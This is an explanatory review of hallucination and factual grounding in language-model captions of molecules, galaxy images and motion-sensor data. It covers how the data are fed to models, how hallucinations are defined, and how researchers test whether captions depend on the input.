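# Hallucination and factual grounding in language-model descriptions of scientific data

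## How language models are made to read molecules, galaxy images and sensor signals

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Researchers have adapted such models to describe scientific data. A user supplies a molecule, a picture of a galaxy or a recording from a motion sensor, and the model returns a description, or caption, of a few sentences. Some claims in the caption are grounded, meaning the input supports them. Others are hallucinations, which the model presents as descriptions of the input even though they are false or the input does not support them.

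Both kinds of error appear in two captions of one galaxy from İnce, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*. One version of their system described a smooth, rounded galaxy, between a ball and a cigar in shape, and added: "There are signs that the galaxy is currently merging with another galaxy." That matches the answers of volunteers who inspected the image. Another version also described a smooth, rounded galaxy, but "showing no signs of merging or being in a state of merger". It also ruled out "histological changes", a term from the study of body tissue. The stray term might alert a reader to a problem, but the mistake about the merger would not, because it reads like ordinary astronomy.

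How such a sentence comes about depends partly on how the data get into the model. Researchers usually type the data out as text, draw them as a picture, or pass them through a separate network that turns them into numbers the language model can use.

### Data as text

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. It can therefore take in any data written as a line of text. Chemists already had a suitable notation in SMILES, which writes a molecule's atoms and bonds as a string of characters. For example, the negatively charged form of GABA, a signalling chemical in the brain, is written `NCCCC(=O)[O-]`. The string represents a nitrogen atom, a chain of four carbons, an oxygen on a double bond, and a second oxygen that carries the charge, with the hydrogens left implicit. Changing `[O-]` to `O` gives the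 neutral acid, a different substance with a different description.

In *Text2Mol*, Edwards, Zhai and Ji treated the search for a molecule that fits a description as a problem of matching two languages. Edwards, Lai and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to translation in *Translation between Molecules and Natural Language*. They trained a model, MolT5, on large amounts of ordinary text and molecule strings, and introduced molecule captioning, the task of translating a molecule string into a written description.

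However, a string can place two atoms far apart even when they are next to each other in a ring. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MolCA*, argue that language models do not perceive the two-dimensional graph of atoms and bonds, which chemists rely on. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Large Molecular Language Model via Relation-aware Multimodal Collaboration*, compared models that received molecules as strings, as graphs or as three-dimensional shapes. Captioning was worst with strings, which scored 25.4, compared with 32.1 for graphs and 30.7 for shapes. For one computed energy, strings gave a slightly smaller error than graphs, but the error with shapes was about a fifth of either.

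Measurements can also be given to a model as numbers written out in text. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) does this with series such as air-quality readings and retail sales, most of them short. Motion sensors produce far more numbers. A phone or watch typically records acceleration along three axes and rotation about three, so even at a low rate of ten readings a second it produces 60 numbers a second. *LLaSA* (Imran, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used a language model with an input limit of 2,048 tokens. At one token per number, about 34 seconds of movement would reach that limit, and a number with six decimal places usually takes several tokens.

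### Data as pictures

A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text, so another option is to draw the data, using a line plot for a numeric series. Zhou and colleagues supply a line plot alongside the values written as text, and vary the line's colour and thickness so that models do not depend on one style.

Galaxy images are closer to plots than to photographs. A telescope records brightness through one filter at a time, and software turns those measurements into colours. Some images include infrared light, which is invisible to the eye. In *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues (2021) describe how they make images for one large survey. They multiply the brightness in each of three bands by a constant, which a colleague chose by eye to give typical galaxies a pleasing range of colour. They reduce the colour saturation of the faintest pixels, where a single photon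 could otherwise produce a vivid speckle. Then they compress the brightness scale so that a bright core and faint outer arms are both visible. A caption that mentions "bluish" arms therefore reflects these choices as well as the galaxy itself.

General-purpose VLMs can caption galaxy images without special training. Koblischke, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Search for 100M+ Galaxy Images Using AI-Generated Captions*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. One caption, which they chose as an example of failure, describes a "prominent straight stellar bar" and "loosely wound bluish spiral arms", neither of which is apparent in the image.

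### Data through an encoder and a projector

In most VLMs, an encoder processes the picture before the language model receives anything. An encoder is a network that turns raw data into lists of numbers that summarise it. One already trained on galaxies, motion signals or molecules can replace the one trained on photographs, and İnce and colleagues built their system on this idea.

These systems first run the input through an encoder made for that kind of data. All the encoders are frozen, meaning that training does not change them.

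| Input | Encoder | Length of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image of a galaxy | Zoobot ConvNeXt, in three sizes | 640, 768 or 1,024 numbers |
| Accelerometer and gyroscope readings | LIMU-BERT | 720 numbers |
| Graph of a molecule's atoms and bonds | MolCA | 768 numbers |

This step loses some detail. For the motion signals, İnce and colleagues average neighbouring stretches of the encoder's output and join the results into a single list of 720 numbers. This lowers the resolution in time, so a brief jolt may leave little trace. The language model cannot recover detail missing from the list, and any description of it would be a guess.

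The second step is the projector. An encoder's numbers have the wrong length for a language model and, worse, follow a code of their own: the fifth number might track roundness in one encoder and nothing nameable in another. A projector is a small network that converts them into the form the language model uses for its own tokens. Here it has two layers. If $e$ is the encoder's summary, the projector computes

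$$z = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 e + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are grids of adjustable weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are adjustable offsets, and GELU is a smooth curve that damps negative values and lets large positive ones through. Without that curve the two layers would collapse into one. The result $z$ has the same length as the list that represents a token. The projector is tiny beside what it feeds, with roughly 3.7 million adjustable numbers against eight billion in the language model.

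Third, the system joins $z$ to a written instruction and passes both to a language model that is also frozen, Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes the caption. For molecules, the prompt includes the SMILES string as well, so that experiment combines two routes.

That leaves the projector to be trained. İnce and colleagues first train it on ordinary images, audio and video with captions. They then train a second network, a hypernetwork, that takes a handful of examples of a new kind of data and generates an adjustment to the projector's first layer. Finally, they fine-tune the adjusted projector on those same examples, of which there may be as few as 32. For comparison, they also trained projectors from scratch. The two captions of the merging galaxy come from this comparison, in which both systems had the same encoder, the same language model and 128 training examples. The system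 with the hypernetwork's projector produced the correct caption, and the one with the projector trained from scratch produced the false one. The false caption was still fluent because Llama could already write good English before it was connected to the encoder.

Among other groups, Imran and colleagues use a single layer for their sensor projector, while Park and colleagues use a more elaborate projector that merges strings, graphs and shapes. Zaman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AstroLLaVA*, kept a general-purpose image encoder and fine-tuned the projector and language model on about 30,000 captioned astronomical pictures. This barely improved the model's galaxy descriptions, which scored 0.597 for similarity to the correct galaxy types, against 0.594 for the unadapted model and 0.591 for a larger one. They suspect the encoder that all three share, though they also note that their training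 pictures came mostly from public outreach and may have taught the model little about classifying galaxies. If the encoder is the cause, a better language model would write better prose but would still have the same limited information about the image.

### How the caption gets written

By whichever route the data arrive, the model produces its caption in the same way. Park and colleagues write the rule for molecules as

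$$p(Y \mid M, T) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} p(y_i \mid M, T, Y_{<i})$$

$M$ is the molecule, in the form the language model receives it, and $T$ is the instruction. $Y$ is the whole caption of $K$ tokens, and $Y_{<i}$ is the part before token $i$. The probability of a caption is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second given the first, and so on to the end, with each probability also conditioned on the molecule and the instruction. The same formula works for a galaxy or a motion signal, and Imran and colleagues use it with sensor data in place of $M$.

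During training, the model receives an input together with a reference text, a description that the researchers accept as correct. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token in that text. The penalty for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it, so the penalty is zero at a probability of 1 and grows as the probability falls.

Suppose nine out of ten reference captions use the word "no" when they mention a merger. A model that doesn't use the image can give "no" a probability of 0.9, and its average penalty at that word will be about 0.33. A model that could detect every merger would have no penalty there. Training therefore pushes the model to use the image wherever the projector can find the merger in the encoder's output. Where it can't, a probability of 0.9 gives the lowest average penalty, so training pushes the model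 towards that instead.

When generating text, İnce and colleagues' model picks the most probable token at every step. With this method, the model that ignores the picture writes "no" for all ten galaxies, so nine captions are true and the tenth, which has the same wording, is false.

The formula never compares the finished sentence with the galaxy. It compares the model's output with a reference text during training, and no such text is available when the model is in use. The training penalty depends only on probabilities, so it can be as large for a harmless synonym as for a factual error.

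### The data behind the experiments

Much of the research draws on a few datasets. The one for molecules is ChEBI-20, which contains 33,010 pairs of molecules and text descriptions. According to *LatentChem* (2026), the dataset's creators took compounds from PubChem, a public chemical database, and paired each with its description in ChEBI, a database of biologically relevant chemicals, keeping only descriptions longer than 20 tokens. *Classical structural priors improve neural molecular representations in molecule language models* (2026) still tests on it, using the customary split of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The entry for the charged form of GABA describes it as a gamma-amino acid anion and a human metabolite. A chemist could work out the first from the SMILES string, but the second is a fact about human biology that the string doesn't contain.

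For galaxies, the common source is Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers answer questions about images online. Simmons, Lintott and colleagues (2016), in *Galaxy Zoo*, report the results for nearly 50,000 Hubble images, with about 40 volunteers per galaxy. The questions form a tree. Volunteers first say whether the object is a smooth galaxy, a galaxy with features or a disk, or a star or artefact. Only those who choose "features or disk" are asked about clumps, bars, spiral arms and the central bulge, but everyone who sees a galaxy is asked about mergers. Walmsley and colleagues collected another 7.5 million responses, covering 314,000 galaxies from a different survey.

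İnce and colleagues created CAPDELS, a set of galaxy captions, by giving a language model the Hubble set's answers to fixed questions. The model never received the images. About 8,000 of the galaxies had clear enough answers, but some 6,000 of those shared two combinations of answers. After the researchers thinned out the galaxies with those combinations, 2,045 galaxies remained, with three captions each.

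SensorCaps, from Imran and colleagues, pairs each of 35,960 accelerometer and gyroscope recordings with a caption of at most 25 words and a step-by-step narration of up to 500. Each sample also records the activity, such as walking or sitting, and the sensor's position on the body. CaTS-Bench covers numeric series from eleven fields, including crime, agriculture and border crossings. Its core is 1,746 machine-drafted captions that people rewrote. Zhou and colleagues withhold the mean, minimum and maximum from the models they test, so the models have to work them out from the series.

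### Why the errors are hard to see

Anyone can spot the mistake if a caption puts a dog in a photograph of an empty beach, but mistakes about molecules can be harder to see. For the charged form of GABA, the hypernetwork version of İnce and colleagues' system wrote that the molecule was a glycerophospholipid, a type of fat found in cell membranes. Every glycerophospholipid contains phosphorus, but the string in the prompt, `NCCCC(=O)[O-]`, has no `P`. A chemist would catch this at a glance, but a reader who doesn't know what a glycerophospholipid is would have no way to notice the error.

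Motion signals are worse, since even specialists do not normally read them by eye. One SensorCaps text describes a person standing still and gives the accelerometer reading as about 9.8 metres per second squared, which is correct because an accelerometer at rest registers gravity. Most people would take that reading as a sign of rapid movement, and would find a caption that said so more believable than the true one.

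A galaxy image may not show enough detail to settle whether a caption is right. Simmons and colleagues stopped collecting volunteers' answers early for 11,837 images that were too faint for more votes to help. Volunteers had begun tagging such objects "FHB", for "Faint Hubble Blob". The astronomers also say they do not know the true classification of even a modest fraction of the sample.

Often nobody checks a model's description against the data. Zhou and colleagues observe that analysts and policymakers rarely inspect a raw series and rely on a written summary, so the people best placed to notice an error usually see only the summary. Koblischke and colleagues used captions of 255,948 galaxies to train a search engine, at a total cost of about $150. Spending ten seconds on each caption would take one person about 700 hours.

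## What counts as a hallucination in a description of data

To count the errors in a caption, one must first split it into claims and decide what makes a claim an error. It helps to ask whether the claim is true of the object the data came from, such as a molecule, galaxy or person, and whether the input supports the claim, meaning that someone who knows how to read such data could infer it from the input. The two answers can differ because the input is only a partial record of the object. A motion recording from a phone can illustrate all four combinations of answers.

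| | The input supports the claim | The input does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | Grounded and true: "The phone is moving in a steady rhythm", and it is. | Ungrounded but true: "The user is outdoors", and happens to be. |
| False | Grounded but false: "The user is still", when the phone is on a table and its owner is pacing the room. | Ungrounded and false: "The user is outdoors", when the user is in a gym. |

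An accelerometer does not register sky or walls, so a model that writes "outdoors" about a user in the park could just as well write it about a user in the gym. That is a reason to count the claim as a hallucination even when it is true, if the caption presents it as something the data show. The false claim about the motionless user also counts, but even a perfect reader of the recording would make the same mistake. Reporting such cases separately is worthwhile because only better data would prevent them.

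Some false claims directly contradict the input, such as "violent shaking" when the readings never change. Anyone with the recording can catch that error, but catching a false claim that the recording was made outdoors requires someone who was there.

A claim is a hallucination if the data don't support it, even if nobody knows whether it is true. For example, a model might say that a faint blob in a Galaxy Zoo image has spiral arms when the image doesn't support this, and no one may ever prove it wrong. Other claims are too specific. If the readings support "walking" and the model writes "walking to work", only "to work" is unsupported.

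Omissions need to be counted separately from hallucinations. The caption "This is a galaxy" contains no hallucination but is nearly useless. Whether a missing fact matters depends on what the reader needs, so omissions can't be identified from the data alone.

### What researchers compare a claim with

Published definitions of hallucination differ mainly in the standard they use to judge a model's output. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Feng (2025) calls this standard the reference "world", which might be a source text or a knowledge base, and argues that evaluators should state which one they assume.

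*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination relative to the input, which it calls the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination is text that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In one example, the source is a table of basketball results in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. A generated report that gives the record as 18–4 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The statement that Houston has won six of its last seven games is extrinsic because it may be true, but the table doesn't contain the information needed to check it.

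Extrinsic text can therefore be true, and Ji and colleagues accept that it can add useful background. They also report that tolerance for it is very low when the source is data and higher in open-ended conversation. They use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the source and "factuality" to mean agreement with knowledge of the world. These terms correspond to the questions of support and truth, respectively.

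*How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) judges descriptions of molecules by whether they are true in reality. A model hallucinates if, given a SMILES string and a question, it outputs scientific entities that do not exist or are false of the molecule. An entity is a term for a structure, property, application or natural source. By this definition, a true fact is never a hallucination, however the model arrived at it. In practice, the researchers have to check outputs against reference answers and database descriptions, so a true claim can look like an error if those texts omit it.

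In *Less for More*, Gkoumas and Liakata (2024) compare a molecule caption with its reference text. They define hallucination as "the introduction of information not present in the reference text", so any added fact counts as an error, even if it is true. Their score is more lenient because it measures contradiction, and an added fact need not contradict the reference. They treat omissions separately as coverage, which is how much of the reference's information appears in the caption.

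The most detailed instructions come from work on ordinary photographs. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, asked annotators to mark text that is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be" given the image. Annotators should mark "a beach in Thailand" if the image shows a generic tropical beach, but not "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. They should also mark as few characters as possible, so in "The man is a teacher" they would normally mark only "teacher".

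Even with these instructions, annotators often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a randomly selected answer contained any hallucination was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a model described a black sheep as grazing. All three annotators marked an invention, but one marked the entire answer and the other two marked different parts of it. People annotating descriptions of molecules or sensor signals would have the same difficulties and would also need expertise.

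### One molecule, claim by claim

The charged form of GABA is a good test because its structure is so simple. İnce and colleagues print its reference text beside the outputs of several versions of their system. They fine-tuned the projector of one version on 2,048 molecules without the hypernetwork's adjustment, and that version's output described the ion as "a tetracyclic compound", meaning one with four rings. The table breaks the two texts into their main claims.

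| Text | Claim | Can a chemist check it from the structure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | It is a gamma-amino acid anion | Yes | True |
| Reference | It forms when the carboxy group of GABA loses a proton | Yes | True |
| Reference | It is a human metabolite | No | True |
| Reference | It derives from a butyrate | Yes, in the database's sense of "derives" | True |
| Reference | It is the conjugate base of GABA | Yes | True |
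| Generated | It has four rings | Yes | False |
| Generated | It consists of cyclohexene units with hydroxyl and ketone groups | Yes | False |
| Generated | It is a plant metabolite | No | True, but missing from the reference |
| Generated | It is a polyphenol | Yes | False |
| Generated | It derives from a cyclohexene | Yes | False |

The string `NCCCC(=O)[O-]` is enough to check eight of the ten claims. The nitrogen is attached to the third carbon from the carboxy group, the gamma position, and the charged oxygen has lost its proton. A conjugate base is what remains of an acid after that loss, so the reference contains the same fact twice. "Derives from a butyrate" describes structure, although it sounds like a claim about how the body makes the ion. The database calls the relation "has functional parent", and butyrate has the same four-carbon chain without the nitrogen.

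The false claims are just as easy to check. SMILES marks a ring with a pair of matching digits, and this string has no digits, so the ion has no ring. That rules out both cyclohexene and the polyphenol, which contain rings. Cyclohexene also has six carbons, while the ion has only four. One compound name in the generated text ends in "1,4,5-diol", which lists three positions for two hydroxyl groups, so it isn't a proper name for any molecule.

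Checking "plant metabolite" requires a search beyond the structure. ChEBI's *γ-aminobutyrate* entry lists human metabolite as the ion's only biological role, so a checker who relied on that list would reject the claim. But ChEBI's definition of a plant metabolite, which ZFIN's *plant metabolite* page reproduces, covers any metabolite that a metabolic reaction in plants produces, and GABA fits that definition. Scientists first discovered GABA in potato tubers, according to the review *Advances in Plant GABA Research*. Another review, *Emerging Roles of γ Aminobutyric Acid (GABA) Gated Channels in Plant Stress*, describes it as ubiquitous in plants, where researchers had mainly regarded it as a metabolite. The ChEBI entry also includes a 2011 comment about a possible role in legumes.

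The reviews discuss GABA in general rather than this ion. But ChEBI assigns "human metabolite" to both the ion and the neutral acid, and the same treatment would make "plant metabolite" true of both. The model's claim was probably true by chance, because the rest of its caption describes a different and partly impossible compound.

The definitions all reject the four rings, but they disagree about the two metabolite claims.

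| Definition | "Human metabolite" | "Plant metabolite" | "Tetracyclic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Extrinsic hallucination, though true | Extrinsic hallucination, though true | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Li and colleagues | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination, though a list of known facts may lack it | Hallucination |
| Gkoumas and Liakata | Not a hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
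| Mickus and colleagues, with the structure in place of the image | Depends on whether the structure identifies the molecule, as the Eiffel Tower identifies Paris | Same as for "human metabolite" | Hallucination |

The definition based on the reference text is the least satisfactory because it treats two facts of the same kind differently when a database curator recorded one and not the other. Truth is a better standard, but it can be hard to establish even for a familiar compound. FooDB's *4-Aminobutyric acid* (2010) entry describes GABA as practically insoluble in water, while *Advances in Plant GABA Research* describes it as highly soluble.

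### Roles, histories and activities

A molecule's biological role can be hard to judge even with a good database. ChEBI lists neurotransmitter, signalling molecule and anticonvulsant among the roles of neutral GABA, but none of these for the ion, which differs by a single proton. If a model's caption calls the ion a neurotransmitter, only the entry for neutral GABA supports it. A chemist might reasonably say that the role belongs to the substance in the body, whichever form someone has drawn. Whether the caption is true then depends partly on a convention about what it describes.

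"Secular evolution" raises a different problem because it describes a galaxy's history, which one image cannot show directly. Astronomers use the term for slow change in a galaxy, often driven by its own bar or spiral arms, as opposed to the sudden change that a merger brings. Suppose a model describes a barred spiral galaxy as shaped by secular evolution. The image may well show a bar and no sign of a merger. The claim fits those features and may be a good hypothesis, but an old merger could have left no visible trace. A reference text built from Galaxy Zoo answers would not help much, since volunteers classify what a galaxy looks like and are not asked how its bar or bulge formed.

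"The user is walking" is also an inference, but a stronger one. İnce and colleagues print a SensorCaps reference text that goes from peaks and troughs in the readings to rhythmic steps, and then to walking. Someone could fake the pattern by shaking a phone, but data can support a claim without making it certain. The data must make the claim much more likely than its ordinary alternatives, and a clear walking rhythm can do that.

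The SensorCaps text about the person standing still cites a steady reading of gravity and little rotation, which support "still" but not "standing". Someone sitting still could produce the same values. The direction of gravity might help to separate the two postures if the model knew how the person was carrying the device, but the text does not mention this direction. A model that learns from such texts learns to make the same unsupported inference.

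Hedged wording makes all these cases harder to score. Mickus and colleagues regard phrases such as "it looks like" as desirable and do not want annotators to mark them, but their instructions still require annotators to check the claim behind the hedge. This is sensible because a hedge can excuse a claim with weak evidence, but not one that the evidence contradicts. For a molecule without rings, "possibly tetracyclic" is as wrong as "tetracyclic". A hedge can also leave a claim with almost no content. For a recording of someone walking, İnce and colleagues' hypernetwork version wrote that the accelerometer data "may indicate changes in body position and movement". The caption avoids a hallucination because this would be safe to write about nearly any recording, but it omits the walking.

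### Whether a recalled fact describes the data

Much of the disagreement about "human metabolite" comes down to one argument, which runs as follows.

1. A description of data reports what a particular input shows.
2. An input shows only what a reader could work out from it without facts learned elsewhere.
3. Nobody could work out from `NCCCC(=O)[O-]` alone that the ion is a human metabolite.
4. Therefore "human metabolite" is not a description of the data, even though it is true.

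The argument matters most for new compounds, because a model has nothing to recall about them. Li and colleagues found that questions in PubChemQA, a widely used dataset, often contain the drug's name as well as its SMILES string. When they replaced the name with "this molecule" or a distracting name, accuracy fell by about 21%. Removing the SMILES string lowered it by only about 5%. The models had mostly learned to connect properties with names, so they would give little help to a chemist with an unnamed compound.

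The usual reply is that experts routinely identify an object and then recall facts about it. A chemist who sees the string, recognises GABA and mentions its role in the body has not made anything up. The instructions for photographs also allow this. An annotator who accepts "a street in Paris" has recognised the Eiffel Tower and remembered that it is in Paris.

This reply refutes the premise that excludes facts learned elsewhere. Chemists also had to learn that `[O-]` marks a charge, and that 9.8 metres per second squared is the acceleration due to gravity. Without such knowledge, a reader could only copy out the input, so using outside knowledge cannot by itself disqualify a claim.

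But the reply holds only if the model identified the object, and a correct fact does not prove that it did. Another version of İnce and colleagues' system described the GABA ion as a derivative of glucuronic acid, which is related to sugar, and then called it a human metabolite. The second claim matches the reference text word for word, but the model attached it to the wrong molecule.

The input supports a recalled fact only if it is enough to identify the object, the model has used it to do so, and the fact holds for that object. SMILES strings usually meet the first condition because they specify a compound's structure. Galaxy images often don't, because many galaxies look alike and what is true of a type need not be true of the galaxy in the picture. A few seconds of motion data seldom identify a person, so there is no record from which to recall their age or destination. The appeal to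 expert practice is therefore strongest for molecules and much weaker for galaxy images and motion data.

A description can also give the wrong source for a true claim, as when a model writes that a structure shows a human metabolite. If the model instead writes "This is GABA, which is known to be a human metabolite", the reader can check the identification and the fact separately. ChEBI's descriptions mix structural and biological facts without marking which is which, and models trained on them do the same. So it makes sense to score claims that a chemist can check from the structure separately from those that need a database. A single total could hide that a model reads structures badly if it recalls common roles well.

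### Grounding as support and grounding as pointing

Researchers who work with images also use "grounding" to mean linking a phrase to a region of the picture, usually by giving the coordinates of a box around it. A model can learn to find the box that matches a phrase, or to write captions with a box for each object it mentions. It seems natural to expect a model to invent fewer objects if it has to locate each one it mentions.

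Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, tested this idea by training VLMs built on three different language models, with and without the pointing tasks, while keeping the rest of the training the same. The tasks had little or no effect on how often the models mentioned absent objects in open-ended captions. Requiring the models to give a bounding box for each object as they wrote the caption reduced these errors slightly, but also made the captions slightly less detailed. In most of the cases they inspected, the model still invented an object and supplied a box for it.

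These were everyday photographs, but the distinction applies equally to data. A box labelled "bar" around the centre of a galaxy shows an astronomer where to look, but the bar may not be there. Many supported claims also cannot be tied to one particular region. "No signs of merging" depends on the whole image, and the average of a time series depends on every value in it.

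## Testing whether a description depends on the data

A claim may be correct without depending on the input, as when a model writes "no signs of merging" about every galaxy. To check for this, researchers change the input, keep everything else fixed and run the model again. If the model writes the same caption for a different galaxy, the caption probably depends little on the input.

### Three ways to change the input

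Researchers can remove the input, swap it for another object's, or edit one detail of it. Each comparison comes down to a difference in score:

$$\Delta = S(x) - S(x')$$

Here $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the altered one, and $S$ is a score for what the model writes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical images, uses accuracy as the score. It subtracts the accuracy with an altered image from the accuracy with the real one. The altered image is plain grey in one test and randomly chosen from the same collection in another.

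| Change to the input | What a large drop shows | What could explain a small drop |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | The model needs some input to do well | The model ignores the input, or the rest of the prompt is enough |
| Swap it for another object's | The model needs this object's data, not just data of the right kind | The model writes what is typical, or the two objects are alike |
| Edit one detail | The claim depends on that detail | The model misses the detail, or can reach the claim another way |

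Accuracy requires ground truth, but some other scores don't. One can simply count how often the answer changes. One can also look at the probabilities behind the words, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, do with this quantity:

$$A = \log p(a \mid q, v) - \log p(a \mid q, \varnothing)$$

The first term is the log-probability of an answer $a$ given the question $q$ and the image $v$, and the second is the same with a blank image. If a model gives "merging" a probability of 0.1 with a blank image and 0.6 with the real one, $A$ is about 1.8, because the picture made the word six times as likely. If the picture leaves the probability at 0.1, $A$ is zero.

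These tests alone do not measure whether a description is true. If a model called every merger an isolated galaxy and every isolated galaxy a merger, its descriptions would depend heavily on the image but always be wrong.

### Captions of images that nobody supplied

Koblischke and colleagues tried the simplest version of the test on 796 galaxies. They sent GPT-4.1-mini their usual captioning prompt, which asks for a detailed description of "this astronomical image", but left out the images. The model wrote descriptions anyway. When a second model sorted these into ten galaxy types, it classified 75.4% of them as barred spirals. Accuracy was 11.2%, about what random guessing would give, compared with 50.8% when the images were present.

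The difference of almost 40 points means that the captions as a whole depend heavily on the images, though some individual claims may not. With the images restored, the model still called far too many galaxies barred spirals, which was its largest source of error. It continued to do so after the researchers removed the word "bars" from the prompt's list of example features. The researchers did not determine whether this error comes from the model or from the rest of the prompt.

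An average can therefore hide a claim that depends only weakly on the data. An astronomer would want to know how often the model writes "barred" about galaxies without bars before taking the word in one of these captions as evidence of a bar.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour in much stronger models. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, circuit diagrams and satellite views, and sent them to the models with no image attached. They call a confident answer to such a question a mirage. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. For most models the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt included a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

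When asked to identify the celestial object in a missing image, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars and its polar ice cap, GPT-4.1 described Saturn and its rings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon. For a chemistry question, Gemini 3 Pro invented a molecule and then worked out its systematic name in four steps. Such reasoning would look like good evidence that the model had read a structure.

The 60% figure is broad because GPT-5, the judge, counted every response as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. This included confident answers with no invented visual detail.

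### Whether a missing input is a fair test

A missing image is an unusual situation for these models. Ahmed and colleagues point out that ordinary training data pair each question with a suitable image. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises anything the model does without one. A test with no image shows what happens when an upload fails, but the model might behave quite differently when given an image of a galaxy.

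There is good evidence that how the input is removed or replaced affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate in most categories than when they removed the image without comment. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes-or-no questions about findings on chest X-rays. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of them when given no image, but never when random noise or a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer when given the cat photograph because it showed no chest.

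The best control is a real image of the right kind that belongs to a different item. Ahmed and colleagues tested each of 1,000 questions in turn with its own image, a black rectangle, an image from the same field and an image from a different field. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image supplied | Share of answers that the judge called mirages |
|---|---|
| Black rectangle | 73.9% |
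| Wrong image, same field | 37.5% |
| Wrong image, different field | 23.7% |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which doesn't count an answer as a mirage if it accurately describes the wrong image, and a black rectangle gives the model little to describe. The judge was also too strict. Human annotators agreed with only about 60% of its mirage labels, so the true rates are probably lower, but a model that answers a third of questions from the wrong scan would still be a serious problem in a hospital.

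In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained the same model on ordinary examples together with black images, for which the correct response was to say that the image was blank. The mirage rate fell to zero on black images but was 91.6% on wrong images, whether from the same field or a different one. The model had learned to recognise black images but not to check whether an image matched the question, a failure that a test using only blank images would have missed.

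### Whether answers change in the right direction

Swapping one X-ray for another also requires a control, because the two images differ in many ways, including the patient's build and the position of the camera, and any of these differences might change the answer. The two patients might also share the finding in question, in which case the answer should stay the same.

Lotfinia and colleagues deal with this by making two swaps. They start with the questions that a model answered correctly. They then replace the X-ray with one from another patient who has the same label for the finding, and separately with one from a patient who has the opposite label. Their measure is

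$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR})$$

OFR is the percentage of answers that change after the opposite-label swap. UAR is the percentage that stay the same after the same-label swap, so 100 − UAR is the percentage that change when they shouldn't. The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), the extra change associated with the finding itself.

| Model | Changed, opposite label | Changed, same label | SSP |
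|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. The Mistral model's answers changed with the image, but about as often when the finding was the same as when it was different, so a simple count of changed answers would have overstated how much they depended on the finding. Even MedGemma-1.5-4B kept nearly half its answers when the label was reversed, and those answers were now wrong.

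The same design would work for captions. To test the word "barred", one could replace a barred galaxy with another barred galaxy, and then with an unbarred one of similar size and colour. The caption should still include the word after the first replacement but not after the second.

A model can also look reliable because it answers consistently, even when it isn't using the data. *PSF-Med* (2026) examined how often medical models changed their answers when researchers reworded a question. MedGemma-27B rarely did, but it also had the highest agreement with its own text-only answers (84–89%), so its consistency may partly reflect reliance on the text.

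### When the question gives the answer away

A model that answers correctly without the image may not be inventing anything. For example, it can answer "Which of these is the most common cause of a broken wrist?" from general medical knowledge, without seeing an X-ray. If many test questions are like that, removing the image will barely lower the score, even for a model that reads images well.

Asadi and colleagues measure the problem with the mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. The score averaged 70–80% across four models and six benchmarks. On a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 71%.

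That ratio overstates the problem because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. The microscopy questions offer up to five options. With five, a model that guessed at random without the image would be right 20% of the time, and its mirage score would be 33%. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing alone gives a score of at least 50%. The plain difference in accuracy is easier to interpret if the chance level appears beside it.

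Choosing questions by hand doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) used 60 Italian exam questions that researchers had selected because they required an image. According to Lotfinia and colleagues' summary, replacing the image with a blank placeholder lowered accuracy by more than 25% for GPT-4o but by less than 10% for three other models.

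A more direct control is to run a model that cannot receive images. Lotfinia and colleagues did so with MedGemma-27B-text, which scored 91.8% on one group of questions about chest X-rays. The finding asked about was present in every case in that group, and the model tended to answer "yes" to everything. They therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on cases with the finding and its accuracy on cases without it. The text-only model's balanced accuracy on the questions about findings was 49.4%, where chance is 50%.

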